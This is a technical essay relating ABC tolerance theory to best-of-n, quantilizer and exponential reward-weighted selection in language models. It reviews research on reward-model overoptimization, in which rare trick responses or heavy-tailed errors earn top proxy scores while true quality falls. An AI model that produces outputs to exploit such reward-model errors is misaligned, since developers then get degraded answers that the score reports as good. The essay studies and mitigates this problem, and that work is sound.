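*Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) notes that an insufficient summary usually does no lasting harm when ABC is used to estimate a parameter, because the estimate still converges to the truth as observations accumulate, as long as the summary can distinguish one parameter value from another. Developers using a reward model lack this benefit because they have no growing dataset about a single response. More sampling produces more responses, and scoring the same response again returns the same number. Asking several judges would help if their mistakes were independent, but often they are not. In data Iyengar analysed on a set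 of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

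## Does stricter selection bring the output closer to what was intended?

ABC users make selection stricter by lowering the tolerance ε. Developers with a reward model do it by raising a threshold, drawing more responses for best-of-n, or lowering β. In ABC, stricter selection moves the output towards a fixed target, the partial posterior, but requires more computation. With a reward score, stricter selection can bring the output closer to the intended distribution at first and then move it further away.

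### What a smaller tolerance buys in ABC

With an infinite tolerance, ABC accepts every guess and returns the prior. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the share of guesses accepted also shrinks to zero, at least with continuous data.

*The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Barber, Voss and Webster, 2018) works out what happens between these extremes. When the accepted guesses are used to estimate an average, such as the posterior mean, the bias is proportional to ε². It falls this quickly because the acceptance region extends equally far on both sides of the target, so summaries that are slightly too high offset those that are slightly too low. If the summary consists of d numbers, the number of simulations needed per accepted guess grows like ε⁻ᵈ.

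The best compromise makes the tolerance ε inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of accepted guesses, so halving ε makes sense only with sixteen times as many accepted guesses. The error then falls in proportion to C^(−2/(d+4)), where C is the amount of computation and d is the number of summary numbers, compared with C^(−1/2) for ordinary simulation. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the computation with ordinary simulation, about 316 times with ABC using one summary number, and 10,000 times with ABC using four.

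A reward score is a single number, so by this count it is a cheap summary. But a rule that accepts everything within ε of the top score takes in only lower scores, so nothing cancels, and the bias is generally proportional to ε instead of ε². (This is an inference from the argument that Barber and colleagues use, not one of their results.)

How small should ε be? Frazier, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, answer this for a dataset that grows to T observations. Typically the summary then carries random noise of about 1/√T. The required tolerance depends on what the user wants:

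- For the accepted guesses to concentrate on the true value, it is enough that ε shrinks to zero, however slowly.
- For an accurate posterior mean, ε has to shrink faster than T^(−1/4).
- For valid credible sets (ranges that contain the true value as often as they claim), ε has to shrink faster than T^(−1/2), which means faster than the noise in the summary.

With 10,000 observations, and ignoring constants, the last two conditions require tolerances well below 0.1 and well below 0.01. If the tolerance ε shrinks more slowly than the noise, a nominal 95% range becomes far too wide and ends up containing the true value almost every time.

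Once the tolerance is well below the noise, tightening it further may not improve the result. Frazier and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of 100 normal observations at four levels of strictness, keeping 250 guesses at each level. This took 41 million simulations at the strictest level and 210,000 at the loosest. For the standard deviation, the loosest level gave an error 14% smaller than the strictest. For the mean, its error was 17% larger, but the two levels in between did as well as the strictest. They conclude that ABC users should not automatically set the tolerance ε as low as their computing budget allows.

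These results require the summary to identify the parameter. If two parameter values lead to the same summary in the long run, no tolerance can separate them. *Asymptotics of approximate Bayesian computation when summary statistics converge at heterogeneous rates* (Lawless, Robert and colleagues, 2023) relaxes another condition by allowing some summaries to stay noisy no matter how much data arrives. The accepted guesses still concentrate on the true value if enough of the other summaries converge, but the noisy ones lower the acceptance rate.

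The rates in T have no counterpart for a reward model, but one practice carries over. In *On the Use of Approximate Bayesian Computation Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Vihola and Franks (2019) run ABC once with a loose tolerance, then reweight the output to see what a range of tighter tolerances would have given. If the estimate is still changing as ε falls, the loose tolerance was causing bias. A developer could do the same by having people label a thousand scored responses and plotting the share of accepted responses that are good at each threshold. In ABC the curve should level off, apart from sampling noise, but there is no reason to expect that with a reward score, and the curve may well turn down.

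### A loose tolerance is exact for a noisier model

Richard Wilkinson proved in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* that ABC with a non-zero tolerance samples from the exact posterior of a different model from the one the user wrote down. Suppose the real data D equal the simulator's output at the right parameter value plus an independent error with probability density k. If ABC accepts each guess with probability proportional to k(D − z), where z is the simulated dataset, the accepted guesses follow the exact posterior of the model that includes the error.

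The proof is short. A guess θ survives with probability proportional to

∫ k(D − z) · p(z|θ) dz

which averages the acceptance probability over all the datasets that θ can produce. In the model with the added error, this same integral is the likelihood of θ, because D arises whenever the simulator produces some z and the error makes up the difference. So the algorithm accepts each guess in proportion to its likelihood, as rejection sampling requires.

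The usual hard cut-off therefore amounts to assuming that the error is equally likely to take any value up to ε and is never larger. Wilkinson applies this interpretation to an early ABC study of 445 Y chromosomes, which turns the study's tolerance into a claim about the world that a geneticist can dispute. The sample contained 316 distinct haplotypes (combinations of genetic markers), and the tolerance of 10% was equivalent to assuming that the true figure was equally likely to be anywhere from 284 to 348.

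The same translation explains an earlier finding that a smooth acceptance rule gives more accurate results than a hard cut-off. The comparison used the same ε for both, but the smooth rule's implied error had 60% of the variance of the cut-off's, so the smooth rule was in effect stricter.

*Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) uses a closely related interpretation, treating a weighted loss between simulated and real data as the negative log density of the error. It also compares samplers on a toy problem with a known error distribution. With a fixed number of simulations, a sampler that used the correct distribution produced the equivalent of about 2,700 independent draws, while an ordinary ABC sampler produced more than 11,000. Using the correct error model may therefore be less practical than using ordinary ABC.

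Wilkinson's theorem carries over to reward scores by the same reasoning, though this is an inference. Exact rejection sampling gives the intended distribution only if exp(r/β) is proportional to q, the probability that a response is good. Choosing β therefore means assuming that each extra point of reward multiplies q by exp(1/β). A smaller β places more trust in the score, since one point multiplies q by 1.65 at β = 2, by 7.4 at β = 0.5, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

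Like the tolerance in the Y-chromosome study, this is a claim that can be wrong. In particular, no probability exceeds one. If a response with score r is good with probability q, and the highest available score is r_max, then exactness requires

β ≥ (r_max − r) / ln(1/q)

If a response scoring two points below the top is good 20% of the time, β must be at least 1.24, because any smaller value implies that the top responses are good more than 100% of the time. A developer may still have reasons to choose a smaller β, but the output would then not be a sample from the intended distribution.

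One can estimate the right β from human labels by plotting the logarithm of g(s), the share of good responses at score s, against s. If the points lie on a straight line, its slope is 1/β. If they curve, no value of β is right and the acceptance rule needs another shape. The best value may also vary by prompt, because an idealised reward model trained on comparisons has exp(r) proportional to the odds q/(1 − q) that a response is good. On a hard prompt, where every response is unlikely to be good, odds and probabilities are nearly equal and β = 1 is about right, but on an easy prompt they differ a lot.

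Wilkinson makes clear that the theorem accounts for error in the summary's value but not for what the summary leaves out.

Lowering β also takes more computation than lowering ε. With a one-number summary, halving ε roughly doubles the simulations ABC needs per accepted guess. Madhow and colleagues give a worst case of exp(2B) proposals for rejection sampling, where B is proportional to 1/β, so halving β squares the number of proposals. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, show how to avoid a different exponential growth in computation, which comes from the length of a chain of reasoning. They also treat the reference model as a prior, and they score unfinished chains so that computation goes to the promising ones. If the score of each partial chain is consistent with the scores one step later, to within an error of order 1/T for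 a chain of T steps, the computation grows only polynomially with T. This reduces the computation needed to reach a reward-weighted target, but it doesn't establish that the target is the right one.

### Keeping the top few per cent

Frazier and colleagues point out that most ABC users usually run a set number of simulations and keep the share closest to the data, often around 1%, rather than fix ε in advance. If we use the negative of the distance as a score, this rule keeps the top fraction p of draws by score.

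AI safety researchers have a name for that rule. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction p of options, ranked by some score, instead of taking the very best. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. ABC's standard practice has the same form, with pairs of guess and simulated dataset as the options. (The comparison is an inference.)

A quantilizer limits harm however bad the score is. Selecting from the top fraction p of responses makes any response at most 1/p times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the average harm is also at most 1/p times as large. If one response in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, keeping the top 1% raises that rate to at most one in 100, even if the reward model gives those errors its highest scores. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no response more than n times as likely.

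Both rules also stay within a known KL divergence of the reference model. Under a quantilizer, every surviving response is 1/p times as likely as before, so the average log-ratio is simply

KL = ln(1/p)

which is 3.0 nats for the top 5% and 4.6 for the top 1%. For best-of-n, let u be the share of reference responses that score below the winner. Without ties, the winner is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and the average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n. So

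KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, the same as keeping the top 16%. Ties and repeated responses can only lower this figure, so the formula is an upper bound.

Wilkinson's example suggests comparing rules at equal strictness. KL is useful for that, but it doesn't measure whether selection has moved the model in a good direction.

### Pushing a score towards its maximum

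The analogy with ABC fails here. As the tolerance shrinks, ABC approaches a coherent posterior, which is what a person should believe after learning only the summary. Raising the reward threshold has no such limit, because nobody has observed that a good response to this prompt scores 9.7. A high score can result from a very good response or from a large error by the reward model in the response's favour.

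The Gaussian case is the simplest to work out. Suppose a response's true value and its score R both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.7. A response with score R then has an expected true value of 0.7R. The highest-scoring of 4 draws has an average score of 1.03, compared with 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.51 for 100. Multiplying by 0.7 gives expected gains in true value of 0.72, 1.24 and 1.76 standard deviations.

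True value keeps rising slowly as n grows, but the score overstates it by a margin that grows from 0.31 at n = 4 to 0.75 at n = 100. Among responses with the same score, true value varies with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71, whatever n is.

The table compares three rules in this Gaussian case, each at 1.84 nats from the reference model.

| Rule | Expected gain in true value | Most that any response's probability can be multiplied by |
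|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 16% | 1.07 | 6.3 |
| Best of 16 | 1.24 | 16 |
| exp(r/β) with β = 0.52 | 1.34 | no limit |

The exponential rule gains the most per nat, but it does so by relying most on the extreme scores. The quantilizer gains the least per nat but has the strongest guarantee.

A rising true value doesn't mean that the output is approaching the intended distribution. Suppose the intended distribution is π0 · exp(V), suitably normalised, so that it favours true value to a definite degree. Its divergence from the output of exact rejection sampling works out to

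KL(π* ‖ π_β) = ½ · (1 − 1.4/β + 1/β²)

With no selection (β infinite), the output's distance from the intended distribution is 0.5. It falls to 0.255 at β = 1.43, climbs back to 0.5 at β = 0.71, and reaches 1.1 at β = 0.5. Below β = 0.71, selecting by score therefore leaves the output further from the intended distribution than not selecting at all. Average true value rises throughout as β falls, and at β = 0.71 it is 0.98, close to the intended average of 1. But the average score there is 1.4, compared with 0.7 in the intended distribution, so the output contains far too many responses with whatever else the reward model scores highly.

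The best β equals one divided by the correlation, so selection should be gentler when the score is less reliable. The remaining 0.255 nats come from information that the score lacks, so no rule based on the score can remove them.

In the Gaussian case, a developer who only wants high true value can keep tightening selection without doing harm, but this depends on the errors having thin tails. A reward model might score responses perfectly (R = V) except for one in 1,000, which contains a trick that earns a score of 6 whatever its true value. Before selection, the model's scores still have a correlation of 0.98 with true value. But best-of-n picks a trick response whenever it draws one, and the chance of drawing none in n samples is 0.999ⁿ.

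| n | Expected true value, Gaussian errors, correlation 0.7 | Expected true value, rare tricks, correlation 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | 0.00 |

At n = 10,000, the better reward model gives no gain over a random draw from the reference model. A correlation describes typical responses, which strict selection seldom returns.

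The same collapse occurs without a special construction if the errors are heavy-tailed, so that the probability of a huge error falls off slowly. Let the score be V plus an independent error that exceeds t with probability t⁻³. The true value exceeds 10 with probability about 10⁻²³, while the error exceeds 10 with probability 10⁻³. Nearly every response that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error, and its true value is about average. As the threshold rises, the gain in true value goes to zero.

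Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the reference model in KL, yet are no more useful than it is. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the KL penalty keeps increasing true value. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but training on comparisons doesn't guarantee this. Tails are also hard to check because the responses that matter are rare.

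Neither case needs ties in the score. In the earlier four-type example, a stricter threshold lowered the good rate because a mixed level set had the highest score. Here the rate falls because the mix of good responses and errors changes as the score rises. In both examples, the effect of a stricter threshold depends on g(s) at the scores that selection reaches.

### When is best-of-n close to the best possible?

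Two recent papers prove results about how well best-of-n can perform with an imperfect reward model, and they reach different conclusions. Both measure the output's quality by the true standard, not how closely it matches a target distribution.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the expected true reward of the output with that of some better policy μ, which can be any distribution over responses. The difference is the *regret*. Two quantities determine how small it can be. One is the reward model's root-mean-square error e, averaged over the reference model's responses. The other is the *coverage coefficient*

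C = E_μ[μ(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

which measures how rare μ's typical responses are under the reference model. If μ is the reference model restricted to its best 1%, then C = 100. They prove that for any selection method there are problems on which its regret is at least ¼ · e√C. Even unlimited computation doesn't get below that.

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret is at most of the order of

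C · ln(1/e) / n + e√n

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, and it falls as n grows. The second is the loss from selecting for the reward model's errors. It grows like √n because best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error among selected responses can reach n·e².

If C = 10 and e = 0.01, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.1. The limit for the best possible method is about 0.03. At n = 10,000 the second term alone equals 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound gives no guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-n does lose this much, at any n, so these losses are not just artefacts of a loose proof. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum only under a stronger condition, a limit on the *largest* value of μ/π0 instead of its average. They expect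 the largest value to be much greater than the average in general.

One alternative replaces the exponential acceptance rule with a linear one. It rejects every response that scores below some level λ and keeps the others with probability proportional to r − λ, where r is the response's score. This gives extreme scores much less weight than exp(r/β) does. With the slope set correctly, the linear rule matches the theoretical limit up to a constant, and drawing more responses never pushes its performance below the guaranteed level. In experiments on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the linear rule held steady.

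Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to how that paper, which Block also co-wrote, measures policy quality and reward-model error. Multiplying every reward by two changes the squared error but not which response wins. And if people only compare responses, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists. So they judge a policy by its *win rate*, the probability that its response beats a fresh response from the reference model, and they judge the reward model by the share δ of response pairs that it puts in the wrong order.

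By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method that samples and scores can do much better on every problem. Its regret is at most on the order of n · δ · ln(1/δ), plus a term for the part of μ that n draws can't reach.

The two theorems are compatible. In the 2025 paper, best-of-n does badly on problems where rare responses have very different rewards, which change the average reward a lot but the win rate very little. Which theorem is more relevant depends on how much harm a bad response does. For a chatbot whose worst answers are dull, win rate seems a fair measure. A developer who worries about rare disasters should find a good win rate less reassuring, because a disastrous answer and a slightly inferior one each count as one loss. When responses are graded only as right or wrong, the two measures agree and tuned best-of-n is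 near-optimal under both.

Sriraman and Block also find that best-of-n fails when n is too large, and they use a quantilizer to fix this. They prove that the policy that maximises the reward, minus a penalty for making responses more than M times as likely as they were before selection, samples from the top 1/M of responses by score. In practice, one draws N responses and picks at random among the best N/M, for instance one of the top 50 out of 1,000. The regret is then at most on the order of M·δ + 1/N, plus the part of μ that is out of reach. Increasing N now only helps, because M alone determines how strict the selection is.

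The guarantee is weak for a mediocre reward model. If the score misorders 10% of pairs, M·δ reaches 1 at M = 10, and the bound no longer rules out anything. Selection may do far better than the bound in practice, since the theorem covers even the worst possible placement of errors.

With both remedies, the developer still has to choose how strict the selection should be. The best n, M or slope depends on the reward model's error and the coverage, which vary from prompt to prompt and aren't known in advance. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to tell at what n the output starts to get worse for a given prompt.

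## What happens in experiments as selection tightens?

Theorems about best-of-n have to allow for the worst reward model that fits their assumptions, while experiments show how actual reward models behave. Researchers draw hundreds or thousands of responses per prompt, use a reward model called the *proxy* to select among them more and more strictly, and judge the winners by a measure they trust more than the proxy's score. Human judgement is too expensive at this scale, so some researchers treat a larger reward model's score as the truth and call it the *gold* reward, while others use questions whose answers a program can check.

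In most of these experiments the trusted measure rises at first and later falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

### The first scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the pattern for later work. They used a language model from the GPT-3 family with 1.2 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 6 billion. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs.

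They ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with α and β fitted to each proxy. They settled on this formula when they had only seen results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the rest well.

Under this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL. If the peak comes at n = 16 (1.8 nats), the gain is gone by about n = 4,200 (7.3 nats).

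Independent Gaussian errors, as in the earlier example, can't make the expected gold reward fall, so the measured decline that the β term describes needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they reached a higher peak and tolerated stricter selection. More training data also helped, though Gao and colleagues did not find as simple a law for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the data barely changed the loss, which was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

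The language model's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. This is a little surprising, since the mean goodness at each score depends on what the reference model writes. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, so the result may not hold in general.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and more KL to reach its peak. A safe KL for one method therefore can't be inferred from the other's. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike.

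One of their sample questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

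That is only one question, but it illustrates a limit of the design. The gold reward is itself a reward model with errors, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. A second limit is that the gold reward is a single number, so a perfect single-number proxy exists, namely the gold reward itself. The curves show what happens when one selects too strongly on an imperfect estimate of that number, but they can't show what any single-number reward would leave out.

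### How much of the loss comes from limited data?

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and looked for the missing scaling law for data. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each proxy on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

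The comparison uses each proxy's best result over all values of n. This removes the loss from over-strict selection, so differences between proxies of the same size reflect their training data.

The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. The data rule out faster growth, since √M explained 80% and M explained 57%. For the two larger proxies, with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. Growth was similarly slow when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

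Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by 40%. Another hundredfold increase in data would add 17%.

A simple model explains why. Suppose every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that with M comparisons and a KL of at most K, no method can gain more than

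σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, comes from staying close to the reference model, and the second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. The data don't distinguish the remaining responses from average ones.

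It follows that the KL should grow with the logarithm of M. Best-of-n has a KL of about ln n − 1, so the useful n grows as a power of M, somewhere between √M and M according to their upper and lower bounds. With four times the data, a developer could use two to four times as many samples. (The step from KL to n is an inference from their bounds.)

The model leaves out the main function of a reward model, generalising from one text to similar ones. The experiment also adds data only by adding prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so M = 600 means two prompts and M = 300,000 means a thousand. The slow growth therefore applies to adding prompts, and adding more comparisons per prompt might have a different effect.

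### Where the peak comes from

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests the same design on a smaller scale. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had 44 million. The proxies learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or a quarter of the labels wrong. AlpacaRM, a reward model built from human preferences, supplied the gold reward for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Again, the gold reward often rose and then fell as selection tightened. When a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

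The paper also works out where the peak lies. Replace each proxy score by its percentile u among the reference model's responses, and let t(u) be the mean gold reward at that percentile. Best-of-n then has an expected gold reward of

∫ t(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

In the paper's toy example, t(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at the 92nd percentile and zero at the top. The expected gold reward is then proportional to 1/(n + 25 + 156/n). It peaks at n = 12 and n = 13, where it is 3.6 times that of an unselected response. At n = 156 the gain has disappeared.

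Such a curve can turn more than once even when the gold reward is bounded, contrary to a theorem in the paper. Suppose the good responses are exactly those between the 30th and 80th percentiles and those in the top 1%. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is then 51% at n = 1, 57% at n = 2, 18% at n = 15 and 99% at n = 500, so the curve turns twice. The curve is guaranteed to have at most one turning point if t(u) changes direction at most once. That condition is plausible for many reward models, but a developer who stops testing at the first decline is relying on it.

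To avoid the decline, the paper uses a sample of gold scores to find the peak and sets the strictness there. In an artificial test, proxy and gold reward agreed except among the top 5% of responses, where the proxy reversed the order. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with tuned strictness achieved around 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. Each proxy score in this test corresponds to one gold score, so the proxy has lost no information, and all of the loss in gold reward comes from a selection rule that always favors higher proxy scores.

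### Tests with checkable answers

Using mathematics problems avoids the weakness of having a model as the gold reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B and selected among them with OASST, an openly available reward model. They then tried to correct the scores by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on responses that the language model typically writes. When the second network predicts these features poorly, the response is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score.

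The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BBH-Hard contains difficult non-mathematical reasoning tasks.

| Task | Score only: best n | Score only: n = 512 | Score and penalty: best n | Score and penalty: n = 512 | Penalty only: best n | Penalty only: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
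| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Over-strict selection lowered scores by about 8 points on GSM8K and 16 on BBH-Hard, measured from the best n to n = 512. A better choice of n would avoid this loss.

On GSM8K, the penalty added 3.3 points even when each method used its best n, so tuning n alone could not have produced this gain. The penalty must carry information about correctness that the score lacks, although it comes partly from the reward model's own internal features. This gain is about the closest these experiments get to measuring insufficiency directly, but the estimate is rough because best-of-n is not the best possible use of a score, and the second network had also seen responses to GSM8K's training questions.

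On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model's score worked best. The second network had trained only on school mathematics, so it had no special knowledge of those tasks. It favoured familiar-looking responses, and selecting on that basis worked better than using the reward model.

Some of the lost accuracy came from missing formatting. The prompt required the final answer to follow a marker, and the checking program searched for it there, but the reward model often gave its highest scores to long explanations that left the marker out. The score was insufficient in a simple way, because it barely reflected a requirement in the prompt that a one-line program could enforce. Other high-scoring responses had the wrong answer, such as one that gave the repayment on a loan as $105 instead of $106.

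In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on GSM8K with three language models and a version of the OASST reward model. The score of the selected response kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer can't tell from the score alone when accuracy starts to fall. They propose estimating the accuracy of best-of-n at each n from logged responses with known outcomes. Under the more cautious of their two rules, a developer uses best-of-n only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement over a single response.

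### More computation without stricter selection

Best-of-n ties two things together, because drawing more responses also makes the selection stricter. In ABC they are separate: one can fix the tolerance and run more simulations to reduce the noise. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, do the equivalent for language models with a method called QAlign. It draws samples from π_β at a fixed β. Each step works as follows:

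1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Let the language model rewrite everything after that position.
3. Accept the new version with probability min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new}, where L is the length of a response. Otherwise keep the old one.

The lengths correct for a longer response having more positions to pick. As the chain takes more steps, the distribution of its samples approaches π_β, which stays fixed. Best-of-n has no fixed target. Faria and Smith show that when scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, best-of-n behaves roughly like π_β with β = σ/√(2 ln n), which keeps shrinking as n grows.

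QAlign then takes a vote among its samples, choosing the most common final answer (or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others). With a Tülu 3 model of 8 billion parameters, a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 samples per question, the average results over five benchmarks were:

| Method | Uses the reward model? | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | yes | 53.5 |
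| Majority vote | no | 62.3 |
| Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | yes | 59.2 |
| QAlign | yes | 67.1 |

A plain majority vote beat best-of-n by 9 points without any reward model, so QAlign's lead over best-of-n is partly due to voting. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it also votes and has the same target as QAlign. It differs by reweighting ordinary responses instead of steering towards better ones. The score carries the same information in both methods, so the 8-point gap between them comes mostly from more efficient sampling.

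The weighted vote also did worse overall than the unweighted one, but all of that deficit comes from one instruction-following benchmark, where the weights cut the result from 72.6% to 49.5%. On the other four benchmarks, they added an average of 1.9 points.

Faria and Smith also trained a reward model specifically on school mathematics, using pairs of right and wrong solutions. With this model, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, and its accuracy began to fall later than with the general-purpose model. On altered versions of the same problems, best-of-n and the weighted vote lost more accuracy than the plain vote, probably because the reward model had learned patterns specific to the original problems.

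QAlign keeps its target fixed, but the target may still be wrong. Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepts about half of its proposals, which makes the sampler efficient but doesn't measure how far the score can be trusted.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the strictness for each prompt instead. Their rule scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and weights each response by

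[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where λ sets the overall strictness and α lies between 1 and 2. Near α = 1 this is the exponential rule, and at α = 2 it is close to the linear rule that Huang and colleagues proposed. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times under the linear rule.

The method looks at the top scores for a prompt to choose α. If many responses crowd near the maximum, it moves towards the linear rule, and if high scores are rare, it moves towards the exponential one. (Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", which is not the same as the heavy-tailed *errors* that make strict selection useless.)

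The experiments used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and n up to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Best-of-n accuracy typically rose and then fell as n increased. The linear rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule also avoided it and reached higher accuracy than the linear rule. A test with AlpacaRM as the gold reward gave similar results.

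Explanations of why this works call for some caution, because the method chooses α from the proxy scores alone. If two reward models produce the same distribution of scores, but the top scores are accurate in one and wrong in the other, the method applies the same rule to both. The shape of the distribution's tail can guide selection only where it correlates with the accuracy of the highest scores.

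### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of selection?

Developers often compare reward models on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which measure how often a model scores the better response above a worse one. This accuracy may not predict how well the model selects responses.

The experiments above test this only in passing. Gao and colleagues expected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would perform equally well under best-of-n, whether that loss came from the proxy's size or its training data. They call their results at n = 1,000 weak evidence for this. But their held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data, which is an easier case than a public benchmark. Yu and colleagues found that OASST selected better on GSM8K than two newer reward models of similar size, and that accuracy eventually fell with all three.

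There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a simple relationship between accuracy on pairs and selection quality. Of the two imaginary reward models compared earlier, the first has bell-curve errors and the second is perfect except for a trick in one response out of 1,000. The first orders 75% of random response pairs correctly and the second 99.9%, yet the first selects better at n = 1,000.

A benchmark of 2,000 random pairs would contain about four with a trick response, and the second model would get about two of them wrong, which few people would notice. The problem would be much clearer in pairs drawn from the responses that best-of-n returns at the n a developer plans to use.

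## What if the base model cannot produce what the score asks for?

ABC assumes that some guess can reproduce the observed summary. If the model is wrong, there may be no such guess, and the algorithm has to choose among candidates that all fit badly. *Model Misspecification in ABC* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2019) works out what happens in this case. A developer faces a similar problem when they require a score that good responses from the reference model rarely reach.

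### A summary that no guess can match

As data accumulate, the summary of the real data settles at some value b₀, and the summary of data simulated with parameter θ settles at b(θ). Frazier, Robert and Rousseau call a model misspecified for ABC if

ε* = inf_θ d(b(θ), b₀) > 0

where d is the distance the user chose. In words, ε* is the smallest distance that any parameter value can attain. A model can be wrong in many ways and still have ε* = 0, because it only has to match the few numbers in the summary. A mismatch is more likely when the summary has more numbers than the model has parameters.

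Their running example assumes that 100 observations come from a bell curve with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but the true mean is 1 and the true variance is σ². The summary consists of the sample mean and the sample variance. Changing θ can move the simulated mean anywhere, but the simulated variance stays near 1, so ε* = |σ² − 1|, which is 2 when the true variance is 3.

Once the tolerance ε falls well below ε*, almost no simulated datasets are accepted. If the observed variance is 3 and the tolerance is 0.1, a simulated dataset can be accepted only if its variance is at least 2.9, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁷.

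Most users never see this collapse because they keep the nearest 1% of simulations instead of fixing ε. This rule returns the same number of guesses however bad the fit is. With this rule, or with a fixed tolerance slightly above ε*, plain accept-reject ABC settles on a *pseudo-true value*, the θ whose summary comes closest to the observed one. In the running example this is 1, which happens to be the true mean.

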